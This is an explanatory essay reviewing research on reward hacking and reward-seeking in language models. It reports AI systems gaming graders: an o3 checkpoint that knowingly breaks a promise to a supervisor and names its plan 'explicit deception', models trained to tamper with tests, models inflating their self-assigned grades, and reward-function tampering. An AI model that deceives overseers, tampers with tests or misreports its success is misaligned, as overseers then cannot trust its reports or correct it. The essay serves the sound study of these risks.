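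Turner agrees that models often find ways to pass tests without doing the work, but he classes this as gaming a specification, not as wanting the reward number. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) notes that "reward hacking" can mean either that training reinforces unwanted behaviour because it scores well or that a model cheats on a task described in its prompt. Either can happen without the other, and they need different remedies.

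In the discussion of Turner's 2025 essay, one commenter describes OpenAI's model o3 as wanting to "solve the task", in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, but doubts that it would overwrite its own reward if it could. Another asks why the difference matters, since a model in use usually has no reward signal to overwrite. The difference affects which safeguards would work. Protecting the stored reward from tampering would stop a model that pursues only that reward, but not one that tries to satisfy whatever grader it imagines, because the second model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about graders even when no grader is present.

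### Why good behaviour cannot settle the question

A reward-seeking model and one that shares the developers' aims behave identically when the grader rewards exactly what the developers want. In a shorter account of their study of o3, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues compare this to a game-playing agent that earned reward for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level. The agent had learned to run right rather than to seek the coin, but nobody could tell this from its score until the coin was somewhere else.

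A developer can usually fix such a fault by training on levels with the coin in different places. This may not work on a reward-seeking model, because it earns full reward in every new situation if it predicts the grader correctly. Punishing it for a lie may teach it only that this grader penalises lies. For the same reason, a high score on a safety test is weak evidence of how the model will behave when it thinks nobody is grading it.

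Some models mention graders in the reasoning they write before acting. A user asked a version of o3 from late in training for a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. In tests designed to reveal such behaviour, two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, and their final actions were aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

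Written reasoning is ambiguous, however. Turner notes that when a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", the phrase may loosely mean "to do well" or echo what people have written about AI. It may also reflect a plan to use reward for some other goal, or a real desire for reward.

Models can also take graders into account without mentioning them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two reports by Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. This shows that the representation affected what the model did, but it doesn't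 show whether the model would side with the grader against its developers.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

To test whether trained models pursue the score instead of the task, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research changed what a model believes about its grader. A reward-seeking model should then change its behaviour to match the new belief.

Giving a model one new belief is not enough to tell whether it is pursuing the score. Suppose it learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, to ordinary loops. If it then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. The researchers saw this kind of inference in early trials, after training a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then on documents about a fictional EU law that favoured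 comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

They therefore set the grader against someone else and made two copies of each model. One copy trains on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other on documents in which these preferences are swapped. The measure is

gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and users don't) − (rate of comprehensions when users prefer them and the grader doesn't).

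If the two rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users has a negative gap, and a model that ignores both has a gap of zero.

A language model writes the documents, about 4,600 for each party's preference, including memos, news articles and academic papers. They describe what each party prefers but never show an AI system acting on it, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. A model might disbelieve preferences stated in a prompt, or suspect a test, though a prompt would be simpler. When the researchers tried a prompt with GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote its code in the users' preferred style.

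To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method always showed each version favouring the party it was trained to please. On three other coding tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to its training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader and this version had learned its role least well. That is plausible, because the training did move the model towards users. The result also suggests that the method is more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for identifying which party a single version follows.

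### How o3 changed during training

The main results concern four checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run for o3. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers used three coding style choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and whether code handles errors or stops when one occurs. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law, which served as a control. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of party pair (six), style (three) and direction (two).

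The average gap in the grader's favour across 14 coding tests grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party the grader opposed. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so greater responsiveness to authority in general does not explain this. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and a test about promises, but smaller and less consistent on longer programming exercises and tasks that included a moral dilemma.

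Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, a model needs a restricted editing tool to finish its task but has to promise a supervisor that it will not use it, so it can succeed only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other set, these preferences are swapped. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

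| Checkpoint | Grader rewards task completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants task completion | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The last column helps to compare rates close to 0% or 100%, which have little room to move. A rate p has odds of p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds. A rise from 50% to 60% and one from 90% to 93% both multiply the odds by about 1.5, so they are about equal in log-odds.

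The late checkpoint followed the grader in both conditions. A model that followed its developers would have shown the opposite pattern, breaking more promises when the leadership wanted the task done. In one transcript, the checkpoint wrote that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, but that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass. It called its own plan "explicit deception" and then carried it out.

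The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had seen any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Believing that the grader rewards honesty had a large effect, making it keep its promise 91% of the time. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, probably because they discuss honesty so much. The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended far more than the early checkpoint's on what it thought would earn reward. A second test, in which a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, gave the same pattern, with a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late.

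### Models trained to exploit tests

Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied two models that it had trained on programming tasks with flawed grading. Both had learned to tamper with the tests instead of solving the problems. This cheating could be a narrow habit or a sign of a general tendency to focus on the grader. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a model that learns shortcuts can acquire a transferable strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task.

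Højmark and colleagues measured whether gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 preferred comprehensions or loops, a choice unrelated to tampering. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour on short Python tasks rose from 33 points before Redwood's training to 86 after it. The documents did not mention the exploits the model had learned, so a narrow habit of altering tests would not explain the rise. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood had already reported that Kimi K2.5 learned to cheat more slowly and reasoned less openly about reward, which gives the measurement some independent support.

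Kimi K2.5 comes from a Chinese company, so what OpenAI's leadership wants is less relevant to it than to OpenAI's models. Its absolute gaps are therefore hard to interpret, but the change in the gaps between its two versions is still informative because both were trained on the same documents.

### How far the o3 results reach

The o3 checkpoints differ from the model OpenAI released and had no safety training. Safety training might have reduced the gap, or it might only have taught the model which answers safety graders reward, and the study cannot show which. The study also covers one training run of one family of models, and o3 dates from 2025. The tasks were mostly short, unlike the long projects that people now give to AI agents.

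Training on the documents might also have changed the copies in unintended ways, and the researchers did not broadly compare the copies with the originals on unrelated tasks. If the documents about one party were more convincing than those about another, that could bias the size of a gap, but it can't easily explain why the gap grew, because every checkpoint was trained on the same documents. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether later checkpoints had learned the documents better or had more time to recall them while reasoning, and concluded that neither accounts for the growth.

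A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and in some tests the copies often failed to recall what they had learned. So a developer who finds no gap in a new model can't be sure the model isn't reward-seeking. More capable models might also notice that someone had changed their beliefs.

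The study does not refute Turner's prediction. The late checkpoint favored the grader over its developers, but it did not try to influence the reward signal, and breaking the promise let it finish the task. A model that seeks a grader's approval only to protect some other goal would also behave this way, and Højmark and colleagues count such a model as reward-seeking too. Their results do count against the more reassuring idea that reinforcement learning mostly teaches models to pursue the tasks for their own sake. In this run, beliefs about the grader influenced the model's behavior more as training went on.

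### Tampering without an interest in reward

In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024), language models that had learned milder forms of cheating rewrote their own reward functions in fewer than 1% of trials. They had not been trained to tamper, and the environment where they did it was not part of their training. Turner takes the low rate as support for his view, since the models could have tampered far more often. The experiment still showed that milder cheating can generalise to tampering, at least after training designed to encourage it.

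Tampering was far more common when Africa and Ting rewarded models according to the grades the models gave themselves, especially on summaries. The effect was weaker when answers were clearly right or wrong. When models classified film reviews as positive or negative, their grades exceeded their accuracy by only about 0.20. One of the two models, Mistral-7B, still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task while also learning to overstate its success. When the grade did not affect the reward, the models inflated their grades little or not at all on arithmetic and film reviews.

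Africa and Ting trained these models with a simple policy-gradient method, so whenever a model happened to give itself a high grade, the algorithm made high grades more likely. This is how Turner says reward works, and it doesn't require the models to want reward or even have a concept of it. Researchers could use documents like those in the o3 study to test whether the models had also learned to seek reward. If the models came to believe that low grades earned reward, a reward-seeking model would start giving itself low grades, while a model with only a habit of giving high grades would keep giving them.

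### Language models in grid worlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted small grid worlds, designed to test the safety of reinforcement learning agents, so that language models could play them as text. In some of these worlds, the observed reward (measured utility) differs from a hidden reward that scores what the designer wants (intended utility). The table gives averages over 100 episodes.

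| Grid world | Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor sometimes absent | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Tomato watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Boat race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat race | Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Boat race | Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told the goal | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Boat race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Off switch | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

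Çağatan and Zhao conclude that models game their specifications without any special training, but several of these results are more consistent with models being confused about the task. To keep models from imitating safe behaviour they had read about, the prompts showed the grid and the available actions but didn't explain the goal, the reward or the safety rules. Without that information, a model may not have known what the task was, and if it didn't, it could not have been choosing the score over the task.

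In the boat race, an agent is supposed to go round a track and earns reward for stepping on arrows along the way. GPT-5-mini got stuck stepping on and off a single arrow. It earned much less observed reward than Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a more capable player that completed its laps, even though stepping on the same arrow repeatedly looks like pursuit of reward. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised both of its scores, but it still did worse on both than the Thinking version, which had received no such instruction.

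In the world with a supervisor, the designer doesn't want the agent to take a certain shortcut, but the observed reward penalizes taking it only when the supervisor is present. A reward-seeking agent would take the shortcut only when the supervisor is absent. All four models tested took it whether or not the supervisor was present. The gap between their scores therefore comes from ignoring the supervisor rather than adapting to a grader.

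An agent can also score well by accident. In the off-switch world, an agent does well on the hidden measure if it doesn't avoid being switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked onto it.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward. Observed reward rose, but hidden reward did not improve and sometimes fell. They think the models start out competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly and settle on it before they discover the safer one. Larger models, prompts that encouraged exploration, and more precise credit for individual actions did not fix this. As with the self-grading models, we can explain the result without assuming that the models had any interest in reward, since training strengthened what they were already doing.

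### Judging the quality of the evidence

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviews published experiments. Three of its authors rated 19 studies on whether each measures what it is meant to measure, covers the whole of that property, and has findings that apply outside the experiment. Each rating was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". Any "insufficient" rating makes the evidence "speculative". Otherwise, evidence for a risk is "highly plausible" if most of the ratings are "reasonable", and "weakly plausible" if most are "proceed with caution". These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of the risk.

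The review rates the evidence for reward hacking as weakly plausible, based on two studies. The study by Denison and colleagues received "proceed with caution" on all three questions, because its series of training tasks may not resemble anything in ordinary training. A 2025 study by Bondarenko and colleagues, which found specification gaming in reasoning models, did better on the first question, but the reviewers had doubts about its prompts. Neither study shows how often such behaviour would arise without conditions chosen to bring it out.

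The reviewers stopped looking for studies in August 2025, so they did not rate the one on o3. They would probably have rated it "reasonable" for measuring the right thing, because it changes the relevant belief directly and the researchers checked the method on models with known aims. They would probably have rated it "proceed with caution" on coverage and on application outside the experiment, because it used mostly short coding tasks and unreleased checkpoints from a single run. Those ratings would make it weakly plausible, the same label as for the rare tampering that Denison and colleagues found. The two results still differ, since the o3 study found a 78-point effect in a model whose reinforcement learning had not been designed to produce it.

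A higher rating would require similar results from released models doing the long tasks that people give them. OpenAI and other developers could run that test because they have the models and can retrain them. According to the review, responsible researchers may never be able to make experiments on the most dangerous properties realistic enough for the top rating.
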